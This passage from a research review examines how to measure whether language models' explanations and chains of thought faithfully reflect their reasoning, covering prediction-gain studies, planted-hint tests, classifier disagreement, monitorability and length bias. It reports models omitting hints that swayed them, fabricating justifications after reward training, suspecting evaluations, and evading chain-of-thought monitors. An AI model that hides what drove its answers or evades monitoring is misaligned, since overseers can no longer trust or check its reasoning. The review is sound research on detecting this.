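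| Tested model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | Highly misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
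| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

GPT-5.2 gave a highly misleading explanation when it had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, contrary to that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

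The label "highly misleading" is somewhat stronger than the measurement supports. An explanation gets this label if all five predictors are wrong when they see it, even if none of them was right without it, so some of these explanations only failed to correct a mistake the predictors would have made anyway. A useful comparison would be how often all five are wrong without an explanation.

Mayne and colleagues also looked for features that made such failures more common. In the breast cancer data, the failure rate was 1.83 times as high when the new record differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. In the income data, changes in education and occupation raised the rate, while changes in race, sex and age made little difference. They conclude that these failures mostly reflect difficulty in describing how the model uses relevant features, rather than an attempt to hide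 social bias.

NSG varied widely between datasets. It averaged 42.8% on the diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so its explanations made the predictors substantially worse. In a smaller experiment on questions about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. An overall NSG of 35% is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations help predict its moral or social judgements.

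No explanation could bring NSG to 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. To estimate the ceiling, Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and calculated the accuracy of an ideal predictor that always chooses the model's most common answer. Its NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the measured 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%. The rest may not all be due to unfaithfulness. A short, true account of why a model made one diagnosis may not cover what it would do if the patient were older and had a different kind of chest pain, and the predictor can also misapply an accurate explanation.

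### Swapping in another model's explanation

Explanations might help a predictor even if they contain nothing specific to the model that wrote them. A sensible paragraph about heart disease could remind the predictor which features usually matter, or make it more likely to expect the same answer again. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. They used up to three models from each family.

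| Model family | NSG, own explanation (%) | NSG, another model's (%) | Advantage of own (points) | Share of gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 | 92 |

A model's own explanation was better than a substitute in every family, and each 95% confidence interval for the advantage excluded zero. The paper emphasises this advantage, but a substitute kept 88 to 95% of the gain, as shown in the last column (the second score divided by the first). With a baseline accuracy of about 72%, even the largest advantage, 4.3 points of NSG, is only about 1.2 points of accuracy.

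The part of the NSG that remains after the swap may come from general information about the task, in which case most of the NSG is weak evidence about faithfulness. Or the models may decide in similar ways, so that one model's explanation is roughly true of another. Requiring both models to have given the same answer makes this second possibility more likely. The swap cannot separate the two, because a substitute explanation would help prediction in either case.

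The small advantage of a model's own explanation over another model's is better evidence that an explanation contains information about the model that wrote it. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short tenure, while Claude's cited a combination of low pay, entry-level position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a new record of an employee with longer tenure and more education. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when given that model's own explanation, and were wrong when given the other's.

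This does not establish that the models observed their own decision process. Mayne and colleagues note that a reasoning model may have an advantage because it can refer to the reasoning it wrote before answering. They found a smaller advantage for Gemma 3, which has no such reasoning, of 1.7 points in the main comparison and 0.8 when they included smaller models. They argue that this is evidence of introspection. In a separate summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that models learn facts about themselves during training.

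Even more simply, a model may have learned from its training data that people who recently joined a company tend to leave, and that belief could shape both its prediction and the reasons it gives. Its explanation would then match its behaviour more closely than another model's explanation would, without any introspection.

The comparison also did not always use the same predictors for a model's own explanation and its substitutes, because Mayne and colleagues excluded predictors from the explaining model's family to avoid bias toward related models. Some predictors are much more accurate than others, so this could shift the differences somewhat, though the advantage appeared in all five families.

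### How much depends on the predictor

These are the five predictors' results across all the tested models. The NSG here is calculated from the two accuracies. A *false change* is a prediction that the answer will change when in fact it stays the same.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | False changes without (%) | False changes with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
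| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 34 | 38.8 | 20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 33 | 35.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 36 | 29.9 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 24 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 23 | 17.2 | 11.8 |

The two most accurate predictors gained least from the explanations, even after normalization. NSGs from different panels of predictors are therefore not comparable. Rankings of the tested models are more stable. The five predictors agreed well on the order (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.75), and leaving out any one changed the panel's ranking very little.

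A more serious problem is that explanations may have improved gpt-oss-20b's accuracy only by reducing false predictions of change. Without explanations, it predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this by 17.2 points. If answers stayed the same in 63% of all pairs, this reduction would account for the entire gain in accuracy (0.63 × 17.2 ≈ 10.9 points). If they stayed the same more often than that, explanations must have made gpt-oss-20b worse at predicting real changes.

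An explanation could help a predictor make fewer false predictions of change because it correctly identifies what affects the model's answer, or only because it supports the original answer. It would therefore be useful to report accuracy separately for pairs where the answer changed and pairs where it did not, and to compare each predictor with a rule that always predicts no change.

The choice of baseline can also change how models rank. In another experiment, Mayne and colleagues also hid the original question and answer from the predictor in the condition without an explanation. Qwen 3 0.6B then had the highest gain in its family, although it has the lowest NSG of all 18 models under the usual baseline. The model almost always gives the same answer within a dataset, so a predictor can learn a great deal from seeing a single answer, and the larger gain is little evidence about the model's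 explanations.

### How much depends on the new questions

NSG fell steadily when Mayne and colleagues allowed records to differ in up to three or five features instead of one. This makes sense, because an explanation of one decision should be less useful for predicting decisions on more distant cases. Readers therefore can't interpret an NSG score unless the report states how many features were allowed to differ.

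Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied the effect of the follow-up questions directly. Using explanations of answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B on StrategyQA, they compared follow-up questions that a language model wrote freely with questions built by rule. The rules replaced a key term with a related one, changed a word such as "all" to "some", added background facts, or altered an assumption in the question. The last rule turns "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" into a question about whether a president would visit if France had a president instead of a king.

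Explanations raised average accuracy by about 0.30 for a weaker language-model judge and 0.15 for a stronger one. No type of question gave the largest gain for every judge and explainer. On questions with added background facts, for instance, the stronger judge had little room to improve because its accuracy was already 0.63 without explanations. Gains were generally more stable on the rule-based questions.

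Part of these gains may come from judges guessing more often. A judge had to decide whether it could infer the answer, and without explanations the weaker judge's accuracy on the questions with added facts was only 0.41. That is below the 0.5 expected from random yes/no guesses, which suggests that refusals counted as errors. If so, an explanation could raise the score by making a judge more likely to answer, even if it didn't make the judge's guesses more accurate.

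The human results fit this interpretation. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers, and everyone had to guess. Their accuracy was 0.614 without explanations and 0.634 with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this explanation as one that is persuasive but does not settle how the model will answer. The language-model judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for people here.

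Explanations also had opposite effects on anchoring to the original answer in the two studies. They generally made Hong and Roth's judges less likely to repeat that answer, especially when it was wrong. Mayne and colleagues' predictors had been expecting too many changes, and explanations made them more likely to stay with the original answer. In both studies, explanations helped language models predict answers, but they may have done so by correcting different biases.

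A more recent paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), tested explanations of behavior in transcripts, using five predictors that ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. The paper suggests that its result may differ from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. Tabular records are perhaps an unusually favorable case, since they have few features and an explanation can simply name the ones that matter.

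### Could longer explanations help merely by supplying context?

A longer explanation may list more features or include facts about the subject that the predictor would otherwise overlook. These could improve predictions even if they don't reflect the model's reasons. NSG doesn't control for this, because the predictor already has the model's original answer but not the extra material.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. The simplest explanations quoted the sentence that had most influenced the original answer. Although GPT-5 mini could already see the whole passage, quoting that sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Quoting three sentences instead of one increased the average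 gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

Chains of thought raised accuracy the most, by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 for post-hoc explanations. Llama 3's chains of thought raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on whether the reasoning came from the model being predicted.

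Leakage can still occur here. In one example, the model writes in its chain of thought that the passage does not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine. The new question is when that office was founded, and the model answers that the passage does not give a date. The explanation practically gives this answer already, so testing on new inputs doesn't prevent leakage when the two questions are this closely related.

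The kind of material matters as well as its length. A fluent one-sentence rewrite of the same evidence gave gains of only about 2 points, and quoting isolated words gave almost none. Chains of thought are usually longer than post-hoc explanations, but they did no better in Hong and Roth's StrategyQA experiments and did worse in Mayne and colleagues' study. In that study, the Qwen 3 models' reasoning traces averaged 722 words and their explanations for users averaged 135, but the explanations had a higher NSG. However, reasoning traces contain false starts and abandoned ideas, so this comparison doesn't show how a longer explanation for the user would perform.

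Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations helped very slightly less when the model's reasoning (not the explanation itself) was longer, with correlations between −0.02 and −0.06. They caution that harder questions may both require more reasoning and be harder to predict.

The swap control partly addresses the effect of length. Every family did better with its own explanations than with substitutes, even the family with the shortest explanations, whose substitutes would usually be longer. Length is therefore unlikely to explain all of that small advantage. But the control doesn't show whether length contributes to the 88 to 95% of the gain that remains with a substitute, because a substitute also supplies context. None of Mayne and colleagues' controls varies the length of an explanation while keeping its stated reasons the same, so a model could conceivably raise its NSG by adding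 relevant facts that played no part in its answer.

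## Planted hints and the classifiers that look for them in the explanation

In a *hint test*, an experimenter gives a model a question along with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is B. If the model answers C without the remark and B with it, the remark probably changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should say so.

Testing whether an explanation mentions a planted hint is much like inserting a word and searching for it, but hints tend to change answers more often, and in a direction the experimenter chose. A model that wrote only what sounds convincing would leave out a hint such as a leaked answer key, because it is a poor justification for an answer about chemistry. Word insertion is worse at exposing such a model, because an inserted word like "exultantly" may be an obvious thing to mention.

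### From a suggested answer to six kinds of hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and two kinds of cue. In one, the user suggests an answer. In the other, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt is (A). The cues changed the models' answers, but according to Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), the models rarely mentioned them in their reasoning.

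*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reused both cues. It always suggested a wrong answer, whereas Turpin and colleagues suggested a random one and kept the questions where it was wrong. In both designs, following the suggestion makes a model less accurate, and if its reasoning never mentions the suggestion, the drop indicates how much influence the reasoning leaves out. The suggestion had by far the least effect on models that split the question into subquestions and answered each one separately. The run of (A)s had little effect on any method that used written reasoning, so it is a poor test of whether such reasoning is faithful.

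In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the test to *reasoning models*, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions, kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer.

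The same researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models used the hints more after this training, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up justifications for the wrong answers, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes.

An average such as 39% depends heavily on which hints are used. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

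Like the CT, these acknowledgment rates are true positive rates, so a model can get a perfect score by mentioning every hint it is given.

### Three readers of the same reasoning

Something has to read each chain of thought and decide whether it acknowledges the hint. Young calls this reader the classifier, and tests how much the score depends on it. He gave 498 exam questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, once without a hint and once with each of these:

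- *Sycophancy*: a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is B.
- *Consistency*: the model itself chose B in an earlier conversation.
- *Metadata*: a block of tags attached to the question includes an answer key, which gives B.
- *Grader*: the automatic grading system expects B.
- *Unethical*: unauthorized access to the answer key has revealed that the answer is B, and the model should use this information.

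All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. In 10,276 of the 29,880 runs with a hint, the answer switched to that option, and the classifiers judged these cases.

Some of the switches may be coincidences, and a chain of thought that omits a hint is not unfaithful if the hint had no effect. *Lie to Me* describes a sixth kind of hint that allows a rough estimate of how many switches are coincidences. This hint only moved the target option to the top of the list, without adding any text, and 186 of 5,976 runs switched to that option. If as many runs would have switched to the target without any hint, coincidences could make up more than a quarter of the 650 consistency cases, but no more than about 12% of the cases for any other hint.

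Young used three classifiers. The first searches for phrases such as "professor believes" or "answer key database" and counts a chain of thought as faithful if it finds one. The second, which he calls the pipeline, accepts every chain the phrase search accepts and sends the rest to three language models, which decide by majority vote. The third uses only Claude Sonnet 4, which judges every chain. The phrase search rated 74.4% of the chains as faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%.

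The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet. The "only" columns count the chains that one of them called faithful and the other did not.

| Hint | Cases | Pipeline (%) | Sonnet (%) | Only pipeline | Only Sonnet | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
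| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two classifiers agree, and p_e is the share expected if each assigned its verdicts at random while keeping its overall rate of each verdict. For the sycophancy hint, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of cases but would be expected to agree on 53.7% by chance, so κ is only 0.06.

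For sycophancy, 883 chains were accepted only by the pipeline and 2 only by Sonnet. This looks like a difference in standards rather than random error. The choice of classifier also matters for the grader hint. The two classifiers disagreed on 543 chains, or 19% of them, and their overall rates are within 3 points of each other only because the disagreements nearly cancel out.

Young also gives the phrase search's results for each hint, but these cannot all be right, because their average weighted by number of cases is about 82%, not the reported overall figure of 74.4%. The per-hint results for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent with their totals.

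### Rankings that change with the classifier

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh under Sonnet (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth under the pipeline (71.9%) and third under Sonnet (81.0%). The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to establish how well the classifiers agree on the order.

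Qwen3.5-27B's drop comes largely from the sycophancy hint. Sonnet accepted only 24.2% of its chains for that hint, compared with 96.4% for the grader hint. The model scored 98.9% under the pipeline, which it could do only by mentioning nearly every hint. It therefore usually named the professor but, in Sonnet's judgement, did not present his opinion as a reason.

Rankings also depend on how the hints are weighted. A model's overall rate gives the most weight to the hints that changed its answers most often, so two models can have different overall rates even if they acknowledge each hint at the same rate as each other. If every hint counts equally, Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh to third under Sonnet, and GPT-OSS-120B falls from second to fifth. A study that reports one number per model should therefore also give the rate for each hint.

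### Mentioning a hint and saying that one relied on it

Young gives an example of a chain that the classifiers label differently. The model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis of the chemical properties it also arrives at B. The phrase search matches "professor suggested" and labels the chain faithful. Sonnet is instructed to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the model used it as evidence, deferred to it or let it override its own reasoning. A chain that mentions the hint only to dismiss it, question it or check it independently does not qualify, so Sonnet labels this one unfaithful.

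Young considers both readings defensible, and which is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone looking for signs of outside influence would find it useful to know that the professor's opinion was in the prompt, even if the model writes that it ignored it. Someone who wants to know why the model chose B would be misled, because the model had chosen another option before the hint was added. The stricter standard seems to be a better test of faithfulness, since an explanation should give the reasons for an answer, not just mention the hint. But it can be too strict. The professor's opinion may have led the model to look for arguments for B, and one of those arguments may then have led it to choose B. The chain would leave out why the search began but describe the rest accurately.

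Like the search for inserted words, the phrase search can give credit for a denial. One of its patterns for the unethical hint matches statements that the model should not use the information, even if the model then gives the leaked answer.

Sonnet can also be too lenient. In an example for the metadata hint, a model writes that D "appears most consistent with the expected format", and Sonnet classifies this as an implicit reference to the answer key, though few readers would guess from that sentence that the prompt contained the answer.

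The pipeline combines the two standards. Its three judges have the same instructions as Sonnet but see only the chains that the phrase search rejected. They can add to the number of faithful chains, but they can't remove a chain that the phrase search accepted, even if the model clearly denies in it that it relied on the hint. The pipeline's 82.6% is therefore neither the share of chains that mention the hint nor the share in which the model says it relied on the hint.

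Young had no human labels to show which classifier was more accurate. He recommends that researchers publish the exact instructions they give a judge, use at least two classifiers and report the range. The range would be informative, but if one classifier looks for mentions of the hint and another for reliance on it, labeling each figure separately would be clearer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, but in Young's study it scored 74.8% with Sonnet as the classifier and 94.8% with the pipeline. The different classifiers also help to explain these differences, but only Young's two figures come from the same chains of thought. The comparison with 39% does not show how much of the gap is due to the classifier, because Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed between the studies.

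### How much of the text the classifier reads

The pipeline's three judges received at most 4,000 characters of the chain of thought, a limit Young set to keep the prompts short. He does not say in his description of the method which part of longer chains he kept. Sonnet received up to 8,000 characters, with the middle removed from longer chains.

At roughly four characters per token, 4,000 characters is about 1,000 tokens. That would cover a typical chain from MiniMax-M2.5 (median 827 tokens) but only about a quarter of one from OLMo-3-7B (median 3,818). If Young kept the beginning of each chain, the judges would miss an admission near the end, where a model often settles on its answer. A wordier model could then get a lower score for the same admission.

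Length may have the opposite effect on the phrase search, because a longer chain is more likely to contain a match. One pattern for the consistency hint matches "changing my answer", which a model might also write when correcting an ordinary mistake. Young checked the patterns against runs without hints to reduce such false matches.

He found no consistent relationship between a model's median chain length and its score from Sonnet. But the 12 models differ in many other ways, so this does not rule out an effect of length within each model. Judging the same chains again without cutting them would test for that effect directly.

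The score also depends on whether the classifier reads the chain of thought or the answer that follows it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted answer over the correct one. Only the chain of thought contained a keyword in 55.4% of cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, both did in about 32%, and neither did in 11.8%.

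In *Lie to Me*, Young interprets a similar gap as evidence that models recognize the hint internally but suppress it in their output. GPT-OSS-120B used a keyword in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. But the prompt required a single letter as the final answer, so a model that complied could not mention the hint there. Nobody asked the models to explain their answers afterward, so these figures are weak evidence about how faithful a post-hoc explanation would be.

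### Is leaving out the hint enough to call an explanation unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that an explanation that omits one influence may be incomplete without being false, because a model's computation spreads over many parts of the network at once and any prose account has to select and compress. The paper tests three small models with hints in the form of a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata, or black squares that mark the suggested option. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

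Many of these chains passed other faithfulness tests. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that FUR could test were faithful by its measure, which erases reasoning steps from the model's parameters. These tests check whether the answer depends on the reasoning, not whether the reasoning names its causes. An answer can depend on an argument that the model would never have made without the hint, so these results do not show that leaving out the hint is harmless.

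The paper also reports evidence that this happens. The researchers used causal mediation analysis, which separates an influence that passes through an intermediate step from one that bypasses it, and found that hints could change answers partly through chains that never mention the hints. Such a chain does more than justify a decision the model had already made, but a reader still could not tell from it that the hint was responsible.

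To separate incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones, the researchers sampled 128 chains for each question. If n of them lead to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the probability of finding at least one mention among k of the n chains is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With the metadata and black-square hints, more samples made little difference. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is consistent with incompleteness.

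The rise with k supports that conclusion less than it appears to. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains on every question, at least one of 16 chains would still mention it about 89% of the time. A mention in one of 16 chains shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user normally sees only one explanation. The measure also can't show whether the other chains left out the hint for brevity or because the model tends to conceal it.

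The objection is more convincing against broad conclusions drawn from hint tests. An acknowledgment rate of 25% does not mean that 75% of a model's explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use, where there may be no professor's opinion or leaked answer key to mention. A rate of 100% would not show that the rest of each explanation is true either, because the test checks for only one influence.

Still, the hint test has the advantage, shared by few other tests, that the experimenter knows an important cause of the answer. Unless the model switched answers by coincidence, the hint caused the switch, so an explanation that doesn't mention the hint omits something important. This is good evidence about how explanations treat influences that do little to justify an answer. It would be stronger if researchers also checked how often explanations attribute the answer to hints that had no effect.

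### Newer models seldom follow the hints

The test requires a model that follows hints. Mayne and colleagues point out that the most advanced models no longer follow them as older ones did, and call this the *vanishing signal problem*. Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably, and Anthropic dropped the metric for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that model's system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and safety), Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

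A model that ignores hints is harder to mislead, but that is no evidence that its explanations are faithful. If a model switches its answer on only 10 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint in 5 of them, the true acknowledgment rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. With so few switches, a larger share would also be coincidental.

Planted hints still change the answers of some recent models. The 12 models in Young's study, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026, switched to the hinted answer in 20.2% to 44.6% of runs, averaged over the six kinds of hint. His hints were unusually direct, and the unethical one, which had the most influence, included an instruction to use the leaked answer. In some of these runs, the model may therefore have been following an instruction rather than being misled by a cue.

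Models may also recognize the hints as part of a test. In an OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. They did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of the company's coding tool. A model that suspects a test may be more likely to ignore or report a hint than it would be in ordinary use.

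The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a check for hidden messages in the model's chain of thought. Anthropic trained on paraphrased reasoning and found no loss of performance, which suggests that performance did not depend on the exact wording. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that the test used mathematics problems, where a model would have no reason to hide messages.

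OpenAI now reports a set of *monitorability* tests, and has added the results to its earlier system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. A chain of thought can be monitorable without being fully faithful, for example if it reveals a plan to delete files but leaves out the model's motive. It can also describe most of the model's reasons accurately but omit the one fact that an observer needed.

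OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures of monitorability: how well models perform without a chain of thought, and how much they can control what they write in one. Both matter for hint tests, because a model that doesn't need written reasoning can follow a hint without mentioning it, and a model that controls its reasoning text can keep the hint out of it. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

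The late-2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra fits that expectation. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the card reports that the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests.

The card also includes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra for violations. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only a record of the other model's actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The card does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Alternatively, the reasoning may have made the violations look justified, so the monitor was less likely to notice them.

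## How to test whether a metric rewards length

A metric rewards length if adding words to an explanation raises its score without making the explanation more faithful. The formulas for the CT and the phi-CCT show how extra mentions affect the score. Many other metrics rely on a language model that reads the explanation. No formula predicts how extra text will change that model's output, so researchers have to test it. The tests below work for any metric that takes explanations and returns a number.

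### Five tests

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What a sound metric should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with token count | Nothing | No particular result, but a strong correlation calls for the other tests |
| Length instructions | The request for an explanation | Rise only if the longer explanations name more of the real causes |
| Padding | Adds irrelevant, repeated or copied text | Not rise |
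| Shortening | Removes words but keeps every named factor | Stay the same |
| Matched length | Which explanations to compare | Still separate more faithful explanations from less faithful ones |

One test is to correlate score with token count, first across models, using each model's averages, and then within each model, using its individual explanations. Some metrics, such as the phi-CCT, score only sets of explanations. For these, the experimenter can group a model's explanations by length and score each group. With the phi-CCT, she should also report the share of insertions that changed the answer in each group, because that share affects the score too.

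An evaluator can vary the length of an explanation by changing the request from "be concise" to "be comprehensive". If the explanation is post-hoc, the prompt can include the same answer both times. A longer chain of thought may change the answer, so the evaluator can only compare questions on which the answer stayed the same, and these will tend to be the ones the model finds easy.

A rise in the score should be compared with the rise that random additions would produce. Suppose the concise explanations mention 40% of the words that changed the answer and 10% of the words that didn't, while the comprehensive ones mention 60% and 40%. The CT score is 20 points higher for the comprehensive explanations, but a program that added each missing word to the concise explanations with a probability of one third would also reach 60% and 40%. The extra detail is therefore no better than random additions,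 and a sound metric should not reward it.

An experimenter can pad an explanation in different ways. Suppose a model explains that a patient does not have heart disease because "he is fairly young and his cholesterol is normal". The experimenter could add that it was raining that morning, which only makes the explanation longer, or repeat the two reasons in other words, which only adds emphasis. The experimenter could also copy in the patient's whole description, which names every feature of the patient but doesn't claim that any of them mattered.

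The CT would pass with the rain and the repetition, but both the CT and SCSuff would fail with the copied description. The copy should not change NSG, because the predictor already has the description. But Hong and Roth's predictor did better when given a quoted sentence that was already in the passage, so the result is hard to guess.

The experimenter should add the padding after the model has written its explanation. If the explanation is a chain of thought, only the reader should see the padded copy, because the padding might change the model's answer. The experimenter should also test padding at both the beginning and the end. Some judges, like those in Young's study, read only part of a long text, so padding could push an admission out of the part they read.

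One test is to shorten an explanation without changing the reasons it gives, then compare the scores. For example, "the patient is still fairly young for someone with this condition, and it is also reassuring that his cholesterol came back normal" can be cut to "he is fairly young and his cholesterol is normal". A person or model other than the one computing the score should check that both versions name the same factors and give them the same role. Because rewording can affect a score by itself, the experiment also needs a control version that is reworded but no shorter. If the score falls for the short version but not for the control, the metric rewards length.

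**Matched length.** To compare two models, the experimenter can pair their explanations of the same question when the token counts are within, say, 10% of each other. This will often pair one model's longest explanations with the other's shortest, and neither may be typical of its model. She should therefore report how many explanations she paired and whether the result changes when she allows a larger difference in length.

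Padding and shortening are sensitive tests because each compares two scores for the same explanation. With 500 explanations and a standard deviation of 20 points in the differences, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is under 2 points. That may still be too wide. In Mayne and colleagues' study, a model's own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG higher than substitutes, so a padding effect of 2 points could account for much of that gap. Experimenters should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, because failing to detect an effect in a small sample is weak evidence that there isn't one.

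### Why a correlation is not enough

Longer explanations may score higher because they name more real causes. If a diagnosis depended on age, chest pain and cholesterol, an explanation that names all three should score higher than one that names only age, and it will usually be longer. A metric that showed no correlation with length in such a case would be failing to measure how many of the real causes an explanation names.

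Question difficulty can also affect both length and score. The model may write a long explanation for a hard question, and its answer may also depend on many small influences that the explanation doesn't capture. Length and faithfulness would then be negatively correlated even if length had no direct effect on the metric.

Pooling several models can even reverse the sign of the correlation. In this invented example, each model explains its answers at three lengths:

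| Model | Short explanations | Medium explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 tokens, score 0.30 | 40 tokens, score 0.25 | 60 tokens, score 0.20 |
| B | 60 tokens, score 0.50 | 80 tokens, score 0.45 | 100 tokens, score 0.40 |
| C | 100 tokens, score 0.70 | 120 tokens, score 0.65 | 140 tokens, score 0.60 |

The correlation between length and score is 0.76 across all nine entries but −1 within each model. The pooled correlation is positive because the models that explain themselves better also happen to write more, but making any of them write longer explanations would lower its score. If the better models instead wrote less, the pooled correlation could be close to zero even though every model could raise its score by writing more.

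Correlations within a model are therefore better evidence of whether a metric rewards length, but they still mix easy questions with hard ones. Comparing explanations of the same answer removes that problem, but a longer explanation may also name more of the model's real reasons. Only padding and shortening change the length while keeping the stated reasons fixed, so they give the best evidence that extra words alone can raise a metric's score.

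### Longer highlights also score higher

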